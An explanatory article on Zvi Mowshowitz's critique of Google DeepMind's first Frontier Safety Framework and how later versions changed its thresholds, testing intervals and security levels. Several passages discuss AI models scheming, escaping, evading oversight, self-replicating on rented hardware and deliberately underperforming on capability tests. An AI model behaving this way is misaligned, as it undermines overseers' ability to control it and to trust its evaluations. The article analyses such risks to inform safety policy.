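# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework

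## What did Mowshowitz review, and what was the verdict?

The Frontier Safety Framework is a policy from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, for dealing with severe risks from its most capable AI models. It sets out how the company intends to detect when a model is becoming dangerous and what protections it would then add. DeepMind published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it a month later in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase and the forum LessWrong.

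Mowshowitz is a writer who reviews AI developers' safety documents at length, often quoting and arguing with them passage by passage. By June 2024 he had reviewed the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two rival developers that had published such documents before DeepMind.

### Why developers publish such policies

Most discussion of these policies starts from a definition in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or training more capable ones until those protections improve. Mowshowitz wanted one change, which he took from the LessWrong writer Oliver Habryka: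 the definition should refer to what a developer *claims* it can handle, because the developer writes the policy and may be wrong.

Such policies are attractive because a developer works out its response before it needs one. People who disagree sharply about when dangerous capabilities will arrive may still agree on what a company should do if a particular warning sign appears. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post from late 2024, makes this point central to the case for such policies. METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short of containing the risks, and offered the idea as a first step that worried developers could take on their own.

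Anthropic was first, publishing a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 that ARC Evals had helped to write, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Each level pairs a model's overall danger with the safeguards it requires. Perhaps the most notable commitment, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, is to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company cannot meet the safety procedures for the level its models have reached.

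OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI scores each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It deploys only models that score medium or below once safeguards are in place, and continues to develop only those that score high or below.

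Mowshowitz had reviewed Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies before DeepMind's framework, and he had mixed feelings about both. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) he objected to the name because he thought no company had yet come close to showing responsibility in what it was willing to train. He suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" as one alternative. He still thought Anthropic had the beginnings of a responsible policy for *deploying* models, and he praised its promise to plan its finances around a possible pause. He liked OpenAI's document more than he had expected. In *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023) he called its critical thresholds too high and much of it vague, but said that both companies had now made real and costly commitments.

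DeepMind's framework was also only the third of its kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as the three companies with detailed policies before the summer of 2024. The 2025 edition lists twelve and quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. California had no such requirement when Mowshowitz wrote, and DeepMind could have chosen not to publish a framework.

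### How version 1.0 worked

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is six pages long, plus a page of acknowledgements. It consists of a set of danger thresholds, a programme of tests, and a menu of safeguards.

DeepMind calls the thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. A CCL is a level of capability at which a model may pose heightened risk unless someone adds safeguards. To set one, DeepMind takes a field in which AI could do serious damage, works out the main paths by which a model could cause harm there, and asks what is the least that a model would have to be able to do. Version 1.0 does this for four domains:

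- autonomy, meaning the misuse of models that can act flexibly and use tools over long periods;
- biosecurity, meaning help with biological attacks;
- cybersecurity, meaning help with cyberattacks;
- machine-learning research and development, meaning models that speed up the making of other, possibly dangerous, models.

DeepMind defined seven CCLs across these domains. One of the two in biosecurity is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. A model's capabilities, as DeepMind counts them, include whatever it could do after reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) or scaffolding (software that turns a bare model into a working system). A model that looks harmless on its own can therefore still reach a CCL.

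DeepMind said it would design "early warning evaluations" for the CCLs and run them periodically. Passing one is a warning that the model might reach the CCL before the next round of testing, so the tests have to be easier to pass than the CCL is to reach. DeepMind aimed to repeat them with every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power.

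DeepMind calls the safeguards mitigations and divides them into two kinds. Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals the weights can run the model and may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it. Deployment mitigations limit what people can get from a model in service, through safety training, misuse filters and monitoring of use. DeepMind described five levels of security mitigations (0 to 4) and four levels of deployment mitigations (0 to 3).

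Suppose a new Gemini model passes the early warning evaluations for that biosecurity threshold. It cannot yet help an amateur to the degree the CCL describes, but it might after the next round of training. DeepMind would then write a response plan based on the CCL, the test results and the intended deployment setting. The plan would specify how closely to guard the weights and what filters and monitoring to use. DeepMind did not decide any of this in version 1.0, but said that plans matching safeguards to thresholds would come later.

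DeepMind wrote that if the safeguards were not ready in time, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or bring in additional protocols, such as more precise tests for the CCL in question. Both options are meant to ensure that no model reaches a CCL without suitable security, or is deployed at a CCL without suitable deployment safeguards. Mowshowitz summarised this step as a promise to halt development and deployment until the safeguards are in place. That is slightly generous to DeepMind, whose wording allows it to use a more precise test instead of pausing.

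DeepMind did not present any of this as finished. In the announcement, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called the framework exploratory and said that the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. They placed the risks in question beyond the reach of the models of the day, which left time to try the scheme out. Version 1.0 itself ends with a list of work still to do. Besides the plans matching safeguards to thresholds, DeepMind wanted:

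- more precise models of the risks;
- better techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities in testing;
- possible additions for chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and for "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against people of their own accord;
- a role for outside experts and authorities.

### From publication to review

DeepMind released the framework on a Friday, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. In the first press report, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Albergotti (2024) found it encouraging that DeepMind was working on more scientific tests, but thought the document gave little technical detail about how it would conduct them. The following Monday, in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, Lue (2024) presented the framework on DeepMind's behalf as a contribution to the summit's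 discussions on managing risk. At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish broadly similar protocols.

The first detailed criticism of the framework was Stein-Perlman (2024), *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, which appeared on 18 May, the day after the framework was published. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was comparing AI companies' safety plans at the time, found the details about testing reasonable but thought almost everything after the testing stage was missing. He speculated that DeepMind may have rushed the document out to have something to show in Seoul, since he had heard that its safety team had better and more detailed plans. DeepMind staff answered several of his points in the comments before Mowshowitz's review came out on 18 June.

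DeepMind has since replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0 (4 February 2025), version 3.0 (22 September 2025) and version 3.1 (17 April 2026), according to the list on its website. Version 3.1 appears to be current. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, described it as the newest edition in late September 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, uses version 3.1's terms to assess Gemini 4 Argon.

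### The verdict

Mowshowitz began with thanks, writing that any framework, even a highly incomplete and unambitious one, is far better than none. He reasoned that once a company writes down its plan, other people can see that it will not be enough, say where it falls short, and press for something better.

The argument is a sound case for publishing a plan, but it gives no reason to think that a weak plan protects anyone. Discussing OpenAI in the same post, Mowshowitz said that a safety framework is worth nothing if the company does not adhere to it, and not worth much if the company follows it in letter but not in spirit. He doubted that OpenAI would honour its own framework, because it had broken a public promise of computing power for safety research. His thanks to a company for publishing a framework therefore do not mean that he trusts the company to follow it. The benefit he hoped for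 also depends on the company revising its document in response to criticism, and nobody could have known in June 2024 whether that would happen.

Mowshowitz thanked DeepMind but agreed with Stein-Perlman that the framework was "weak and unambitious", and said it fell short of his expectations. Six months earlier, he had also been glad that OpenAI's framework existed, but had said that it exceeded his expectations. The difference may partly reflect what he expected of DeepMind, whose researchers had published a paper on testing for dangerous capabilities two months before the framework. Stein-Perlman thought well of that paper and was unsurprised that the passages on testing were the reasonable parts of the framework.

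Mowshowitz rated OpenAI's framework higher than Stein-Perlman had in the earlier review, and he gave DeepMind credit on several points. He liked the decision to treat machine-learning research as a danger in its own right. He welcomed the regular tests during fine-tuning, though he doubted that elapsed time reliably predicts when problems will appear. He also noted that DeepMind's framework applies to all of Google, whereas OpenAI's did not bind Microsoft, even though OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft.

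One of Mowshowitz's main complaints was that DeepMind had left out persuasion, made no provision for unforeseen dangers, and put off the whole problem of misaligned AI. Another was that it had set its thresholds so high that a model reaching most of them would already be an emergency. He thought the gaps between tests were too long, and that DeepMind had not explained how it would tell that a threshold was near. It had described levels of safeguards without saying which threshold called for which level. He also wanted DeepMind to make commitments instead of stating aims.

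DeepMind's own list of future work already included some of these problems, such as misaligned AI and the missing link between thresholds and safeguards. Mowshowitz went through the list item by item and mostly agreed that the work was needed. On those points, the two sides disagreed less about what a good framework would contain than about how much credit to give a first version that lacks those parts. But the list did not include persuasion, the gaps between tests or the lack of firm commitments.

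## Did the framework cover the right dangers, and were its thresholds too high?

The four domains in version 1.0 did not cover persuasion, misaligned AI, unforeseen dangers, or chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz noted all four gaps but did not think them equally serious.

The framework's omission of persuasion puzzled Mowshowitz most. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* he pointed out that DeepMind's researchers had included persuasion in their paper on dangerous capabilities and had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. DeepMind therefore had a test for persuasion, but no threshold and no plan for a model that scored too high. He presumed that the company would fix this.

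Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks were in much the same position. Google wrote in version 1.0 that its existing tests covered them. Mowshowitz thought DeepMind should check for them but did not insist on it. Biological threats seemed much scarier to him because of how they scale and because AI could probably help with them more easily.

One LessWrong commenter disagreed with Mowshowitz about persuasion. The commenter thought that AI research, autonomy, cyberattacks and perhaps CBRN weapons were much more likely to lead to extreme harm in the next few years, so current tests should concentrate on those, and guessed that DeepMind's safety team agreed. This is a reasonable argument about where to spend effort, but DeepMind had already built the persuasion test. It still had to decide what level of persuasive ability was too high, which is a hard question.

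Mowshowitz wanted developers to search for unforeseen dangers as well as the hazards on their lists. Six months earlier, in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, he had made the more concrete suggestion of adding one or two categories for a model's raw capability, intelligence and economic value. He worried that people would feel pressure to hand decisions over to a very useful model, and he also meant the categories to stand in for risks that nobody could yet name.

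### Misalignment

Version 1.0 dealt only with misuse, even in its autonomy threshold. It left misaligned AI to future work, and Google said only that this might require new tests and control measures. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger from misaligned AI was probably some way off, but he was less confident than DeepMind seemed to be. He wanted DeepMind to start checking for it immediately, or at least to explain how its autonomy tests would do so.

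Mowshowitz also objected to DeepMind treating misaligned AI as one more item on a list of risks, because this implies that a model is aligned unless something specific goes wrong. He regards misalignment as the "strong default" and alignment as a special case that requires things to go right.

A developer who sees misalignment as a fault can carry on until a test finds it, while one who sees it as the default needs positive evidence that a model is aligned before relying on it. A clean test result may not be enough if the model could be hiding misalignment. Mowshowitz stated his view in the review without arguing for it, so his objection is most persuasive to readers who already share that view.

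A DeepMind employee had explained a month earlier, in the comments on *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, that the framework started with misuse because deliberate misuse had seemed likely to appear first. Stein-Perlman was more worried about an AI scheming and escaping while a company used it internally to develop further AI.

The staff member's reply is a decent defence of a first version, but it does not answer the objection about defaults or explain why the autonomy tests could not serve both purposes. A model that can rent hardware and run copies of itself is dangerous whether a criminal tells it to do so or it does so unprompted.

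### What later versions added

DeepMind filled most of these gaps over the next two years. Version 2.0, in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while working against them. Version 3.0, in September 2025, about sixteen months after version 1.0, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers persuasion, and treated misalignment more broadly.

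In version 3.1, the manipulation CCL describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google still labels this threshold exploratory and calls the research behind it nascent, which partly supports the LessWrong commenter. But Google now tests for it at length. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has about eleven pages assessing the model against the manipulation CCL, compared with five for the CBRN CCL and two for the cyber one.

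Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks now share a single CCL with biological ones. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds meant to catch harm that is significant but not yet severe. One TCL related to misalignment covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

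Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including the risk from using the model inside the company. It can accept the risk if the safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

This goes part of the way towards Mowshowitz's position. Google needs a reason to think a model above the threshold is safe, but it passes a model below the threshold as too weak to do much harm, whatever its aims. That seems sensible as long as the tests measure what the model can really do, but a stealthy model might fail them on purpose. Google has considered this possibility for at least the CBRN tests, since its Argon safety report has a section on deliberate underperformance in them.

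The framework is still least developed on unforeseen dangers. Google says in version 3.1 that it considers a wide range of risks, keeps looking for new domains and tries to learn from monitoring its models after release. It also uses general capability benchmarks to decide when a new version of a model needs a full assessment, which is a little like the raw-capability category Mowshowitz had proposed for OpenAI. But it sets out no threshold or response for dangers outside the domains it has already chosen.

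### The seven thresholds

Mowshowitz first responded to DeepMind's list of CCLs by asking whether he was looking at the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. He added that he was not entirely kidding. The table lists each threshold in version 1.0 and his reaction.

| CCL in version 1.0 | What the model can do | Mowshowitz's reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware | A "five alarm fire"; OpenAI calls this ability critical and would stop training |
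| Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats | Likely a five-alarm fire in the wrong hands; very close to OpenAI's critical level |
| Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help an expert develop new biological threats that could cause a very severe incident | The same: he treats the two biosecurity CCLs as one |
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security | Between OpenAI's medium and high, and should count as at least high |
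| Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure | A five-alarm fire in the wrong hands, by definition |
| Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Significantly accelerate research at a leading AI laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | "The confusing one": an odd scenario to treat as misuse |
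| Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour | "The singularity", meaning runaway growth in AI capability |

Treating the two biosecurity thresholds as one hides a difference in the dangers they address. Google worried that a model would give amateurs the knowledge they lacked about existing threats. Its concern with experts was the very few biological agents that can do exceptional damage, and the discovery of new or enhanced ones. A model could plausibly become useful to amateurs well before it was useful to experts.

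Mowshowitz's confusion about the first machine-learning threshold is easier to defend. DeepMind reasoned that a badly managed model of this kind could help malicious actors build advanced AI, which would become dangerous if AI models by then had the abilities described in the other CCLs. The harm is therefore quite indirect, and Mowshowitz thought Google would have ordinary business reasons not to release such a model anyway. In version 3.1, Google moved machine-learning research out of the misuse category and grouped it with misalignment, where the danger does not depend on a malicious customer.

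### Can a threshold be too high?

Stein-Perlman had a similar first impression of the thresholds. He thought that reaching six of the seven would be a very big deal in everyday terms, and that about four of them mattered for existential risk. But he also wrote in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* that nobody can say whether a threshold is "too high" without knowing the safeguards that go with it, and version 1.0 did not specify them.

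A threshold has an effect only by changing how a company treats a model. If a company already guards all its advanced models closely and filters what they will help with, it can set its next threshold quite high, since a model just below it is already well protected. The same threshold might be far too high for a company that does very little before a model reaches it. A threshold that stops development altogether can also reasonably be higher than one that adds a filter.

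Mowshowitz's phrase "five alarm fire" describes how bad the situation would be at the threshold, but not what DeepMind would have done beforehand, so it does not settle whether the thresholds were too high. DeepMind did plan to act earlier, with a response plan that would start when a model passed the early warning evaluations.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post raised a version of the worry that this reply doesn't answer. DeepMind called these thresholds "level 1", which suggested that it would require no substantial new safeguards until a model reached them. The commenter guessed that existing defences against jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around a model's safety training, were too weak even for a model slightly below the biological threshold. On this view, a model just below a threshold could already do serious harm, but DeepMind had promised no specific safeguards for it.

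OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high", one level below "critical", after safeguards. Under version 1.0 of DeepMind's framework, a model with roughly the same ability in biology might have triggered a warning test, but it would not have reached a Critical Capability Level. DeepMind would then have had to prepare a response plan whose contents nobody outside the company could have predicted.

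Mowshowitz proposed his own safeguards, which partly answers Stein-Perlman's point. For a model that had reached none of the CCLs, he wanted security at level 2 or 3 on DeepMind's scale and deployment safeguards at level 1. For a model that reached a level 1 CCL, he wanted the highest security and no deployment. If a model reached the second machine-learning level, he would want to delete its weights unless its makers had created it deliberately and understood it far better than anyone then understood AI models. By those standards, the thresholds might be acceptable for deciding when to stop, but they were too high for deciding when to start taking precautions.

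In version 1.0, DeepMind planned to consider adding higher CCLs as AI advanced, which Mowshowitz found funny in context. Google later added TCLs, which are lower thresholds. The CBRN TCL applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Google must then assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but it does not require the fuller safety case that it requires at a CCL. Google now has the lower threshold for biology that its critics had said was missing, but it has no equivalent for cyberattacks or manipulation.

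### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

Google also rewrote the CCLs, so a model that reaches one in 2026 may not have reached the threshold Mowshowitz criticised in 2024.

| Capability | Version 1.0 | Version 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with biological attacks | Significant help for a non-expert with known threats, or for an expert with new ones | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at "severe scale"; also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats |
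| Help with cyberattacks | Automating simple attacks on weakly defended targets, or enabling an amateur to carry out severe ones | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Running copies of itself | Doing so on hardware it rents with resources it has acquired | No CCL |
| Speeding up AI research | *Could* significantly accelerate it if widely used | *Has been used* to accelerate it, with progress substantially faster than historical rates |
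| Automating AI research | The whole process, at a fraction of human labour costs | The work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

Version 1.0 of DeepMind's framework mostly described what a model could do and for whom. For misuse, Google now asks how much harm would follow, compared with a world without generative AI. That is closer to what people care about, but it is harder for outsiders to measure, because the answer depends on Google's scenarios and its estimates of how attackers would behave.

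The changes move the thresholds in different directions. The cyber threshold, which Mowshowitz considered the least extreme of the original seven, has probably gone up, since automating attacks on poorly defended organisations no longer counts unless the total harm is severe. The threshold for speeding up research now comes later, because the acceleration must already have happened. Google argues that no outside group is likely to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research with its models, so the company's own progress is good evidence. The threshold for full automation may now come slightly earlier, because the model no longer has to be much cheaper than the people it replaces.

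### Gemini 4 Argon

What happens at a threshold became a practical question in autumn 2026. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google said on 30 September it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. The next day, Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that trusted cyber defenders got the model first, without its cyber guardrails. Thirteen days after Google's statement, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

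Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached its biological and cyber CCLs, and released the model based on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The layout of Google's safety report fits that account. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on how well they catch dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, but has none on manipulation.

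In the same report, however, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved. Under version 3.1's wording, Argon would therefore fall short of the CCL for acceleration.

The release could be read as evidence that Mowshowitz's alarm was exaggerated, since a model that may have crossed two of these thresholds is on general sale and Google evidently regards the situation as manageable. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that AI-assisted hacking in general had done no major damage so far, but added that "we are playing on borrowed time". A few weeks of public access is also a very short test for dangers that depend on a rare and determined attacker.

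Mowshowitz had also qualified his original reaction. For biology and amateur cyberattacks, he expected a five-alarm fire if the model got into the wrong hands. Google's safeguards are supposed to prevent that, so a quiet period after release is consistent with him being right about the danger and Google being right about the safeguards.

The other reading is that the thresholds no longer stop anything. Mowshowitz would have refused to deploy a model at a level 1 CCL. Google appears to have restricted a model that might be at that level, then deployed it about two weeks later. However, DeepMind never promised to withhold such models, only to safeguard them. With Argon, the CCLs seem to have at least led to testing of the safeguards and an argument that they were good enough.

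The complaint still has some merit. The body that accepts or rejects the argument is part of Google, and under version 3.1, Google may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is about as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. That reasoning is fair for any single release, but if several companies apply it to one another, the threshold restrains them less as more models pass it.

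## Would its tests and safeguards have been enough?

DeepMind's plan works only if its tests catch a dangerous ability before a model fully has it, so the frequency of testing matters. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, Mowshowitz compared DeepMind's plan to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute with intervals of fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI. He called the sixfold gap "at best pushing it".

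Mowshowitz had both rivals' figures right. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and another every three months. OpenAI's rule, which METR quotes in its comparison of the three policies, required testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

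A developer that trains a model with 256 times the effective compute of its last one would test it eight times if it tested at every twofold increase, and four times if it tested at every fourfold increase. With sixfold steps it would test three times, at 6, 36 and 216 times the starting compute. Mowshowitz cited outside estimates that OpenAI would need four to eight rounds of testing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and he doubted that it would do even four.

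In a footnote to version 1.0, Google estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. If both grow by the same factor, that factor is the square root of the rise in compute, and the square root of six is about 2.45. The factor is smaller if better algorithms or extra data account for part of the rise. Google called the estimate rough, but it suggests that in the 256-fold example, DeepMind would test three times while its models grew about sixteen times larger.

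### The safety margin

Long gaps are not necessarily dangerous, because the early warning evaluations have a built-in safety margin. DeepMind said in a second footnote that it wanted to be confident a model would pass these evaluations before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL.

If a model would reach a CCL at 600 units of effective compute, the warning tests should start to give a positive result at 100 units or earlier. In the worst case, DeepMind tests the model at 99 units, gets no warning, and tests again at six times that compute, 594 units, so the warning arrives only just before the CCL.

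Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold margin, but it tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute. In the same worst case, its second test would come at 396 units, and the model would still need about 50% more effective compute to reach the threshold. Anthropic said it made its margin larger than its interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. DeepMind's minimum margin was the same size as its interval, so it guaranteed a warning but very little time to act on it. DeepMind could have fixed this by making the tests easier or running them more often.

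All of this assumes that DeepMind can tell how far a model that just passes the tests is from the CCL, which is hard to check when no model has reached the CCL. It also assumes that the tests bring out everything the model can do, but Anthropic admitted in its policy that nobody could put a true upper limit on a model's capabilities.

Mowshowitz mainly doubted all three companies' assumption that capabilities would rise smoothly with compute. He pointed out that the longer the gaps between tests, the more a company relies on this assumption. It is reasonable for a model's average performance, which is what scaling laws predict. It is less safe for a particular dangerous skill, because steady progress on each step of a task can look like a sudden jump in success at the whole task. If an attack takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the attack about once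 in a thousand attempts. A model that gets each step right nine times out of ten completes it about a third of the time.

OpenAI gave a related reason for not calling its own policy a responsible scaling policy: capability can rise dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. DeepMind's measure counts algorithmic progress, so a breakthrough should in principle bring the next test forward, but only after someone notices it and estimates its size.

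Mowshowitz's objection is a good argument for testing more often, but shorter gaps between tests would only reduce the problem. OpenAI's schedule would also miss a skill that appears within a single doubling of compute. The three-month rule gives some protection against improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompting or tools. The wording left unclear whether this rule covered models already in service, but a DeepMind staff member confirmed in the comments on *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* that the company meant it to.

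In version 2.0, Google dropped the numerical testing interval rather than shortening it, and said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Since version 3.0, it has tied a full assessment to the first external release of a new frontier model and to any later version that is materially more capable. This suits a company that updates its models constantly, and it responds to what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. But outsiders can no longer work out when a test is due, or notice that Google has missed one.

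### Two scales of safeguards

Version 1.0 graded security from 0 to 4. Mowshowitz said where on that scale he would want Gemini 1.5 Pro and its competitors to be in mid-2024.

| Security level | What it involves | Mowshowitz's view for models of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication | "Utterly bonkers", though the major labs seemed to be there |
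| 1 | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models | Not good enough, but better than he had reason to expect |
| 2 | Almost nobody outside the core research team can get at the weights alone | Acceptable for now, with groundwork for moving up |
| 3 | Developers who can still get at them alone must use hardened, closely logged workstations | Worth trying for, if other labs did the same |
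| 4 | People generally cannot get at the weights at all, even together | More than anyone needed yet, but time to prepare |

The deployment scale runs from 0 to 3. At level 0, a model has general safety training and filters. Level 1 adds the industry's usual safeguards against the specific dangerous capability, with periodic attempts to break them. At level 2, DeepMind sets a target for how well the safeguards must hold up, based on a safety case, and releases the model only after testers show that it meets the target. Level 3 means high confidence that nobody can use the capability at all, which DeepMind calls an open research problem.

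Mowshowitz worried less about deployment than about theft, which makes sense because a company can later add filters to its own service but not to a stolen copy. He wrote five reactions to the four levels, so they do not match up exactly, but he thought even level 0 would lead to nothing very awful with the models of the day. He would have liked stronger measures mainly to build good habits.

Stein-Perlman was disappointed by the security scale for a different reason: it mostly covered which employees could access the weights, and at every level below the top one, some employees could still access them alone. He had also assumed that Google, which has a reputation for strong security, was already at about level 2 or 3. The DeepMind staff member replied that the scale left out many protections because Google already had them. These included a programme against insider threats and advanced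 red-teaming, in which hired attackers probe the company's defences. Both are at level 3 of a five-level scale by RAND, an American research institute.

The reply makes level 0 look less alarming, since Google's real security was evidently better than the table implied. But it doesn't address the complaint about employees with sole access. The staff member also admitted not knowing the details, so the reply is weak evidence of how well Google protected its models.

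### Matching safeguards to thresholds

The larger problem with both scales was that DeepMind had not connected them to its thresholds. A level 1 CCL did not call for level 1 safeguards, though the shared numbering could easily have suggested that it did. Mowshowitz complained that "we have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans", and compared the missing part to a box labeled as the place for the plan.

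DeepMind fixed much of this in version 2.0, nine months later. It recommended a security level for each misuse CCL and replaced its own scale with RAND's.

| What the model can do | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with CBRN attacks | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Manipulate people at scale | No CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| Speed up AI research | 3 | 3 | 3 |
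| Automate AI research | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mapping is clear, but several of the levels are low. In version 1.0, DeepMind had equated its level 1, the first step above the status quo, with roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. Version 2.0 therefore calls for less security for a model that reaches the CBRN threshold than the old level 1 would have provided. The comparison is approximate, because Google cited a RAND working paper in 2024 and the final report in 2025. Still, Mowshowitz had wanted such a model to have the highest level on the old scale, which DeepMind equated with RAND's level 5.

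Google justified the low CBRN level by arguing that the people who would gain most from the model's help have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. That argument holds if the thief and the attacker are the same person, but it is less convincing if a more capable group steals the weights and leaks them. Google itself warned that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, Google argued that defenders might also benefit from such models and that stricter security would slow innovation.

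In version 3.1, Google raised the standard for all three misuse domains to "Security Level 2+", which is also meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Example measures include background checks, teams dedicated to insider risk, checks for tampering with training data, and red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers. Some of these closely resemble measures that the DeepMind staff member said Google was already taking in 2024, so the change may have done more to bring the written standard closer to Google's practice than to improve that practice.

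Google also says these levels are recommendations for the whole industry and do little good if other developers ignore them. Mowshowitz had said something similar about level 3, which he thought was pointless for one lab to adopt if others with similar models stayed at level 0.

In version 2.0, Google dropped the scale for deployment and applied a process based on the old level 2 to every misuse CCL. The company develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, which an internal body must approve before general release. Version 3.0 extended the review to all external deployments of a model at a CCL. The process answers the complaint that nobody knew what would happen at a threshold, but it leaves Google to judge how strong the safeguards must be.

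### Danger without release or theft

Both scales addressed only harm from a customer or a thief. Mowshowitz accepted this for the models of 2024, reasoning that a model that is safe in public use is also safe when it is not in use. But he thought a much more capable model could be dangerous even if nobody released or stole it. He wanted DeepMind to define the point at which a company should treat a model as dangerous if it can affect the outside world in any way, including by talking to researchers or having access to other computers.

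The DeepMind staff member had already explained that "deployment" in version 1.0 meant external deployment unless otherwise stated. The old deployment level 2 included some monitoring of internal use, but its purpose was to stop employees from misusing the model. The staff member agreed that the machine-learning CCLs, among others, would require more thought about internal use.

DeepMind has since done some of that work. Under version 3.0, a model that reaches a machine-learning CCL needs an approved safety case before Google uses it internally on a large scale. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers uses such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. The new wording is better because a few copies of a model with access to security systems could do more damage than thousands summarising documents.

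However, Google requires these deployment safeguards only for external release and high-risk internal use, "not further development". It still secures the weights of a model in training or testing, which it says also guards against the model copying itself elsewhere. But it never requires special precautions just because testers are interacting with a model, which is the stage Mowshowitz had in mind.

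### The tests in practice: Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November under version 3.0 of the framework, shows how the tests worked on a real model. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, though it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Mowshowitz reviewed the report that month in his blog post *Gemini 3*. He did not think the model posed a frontier safety problem, and he accepted Google's finding that it was well short of the thresholds for AI research. But he found the report "highly frustrating" because it left out so many results.

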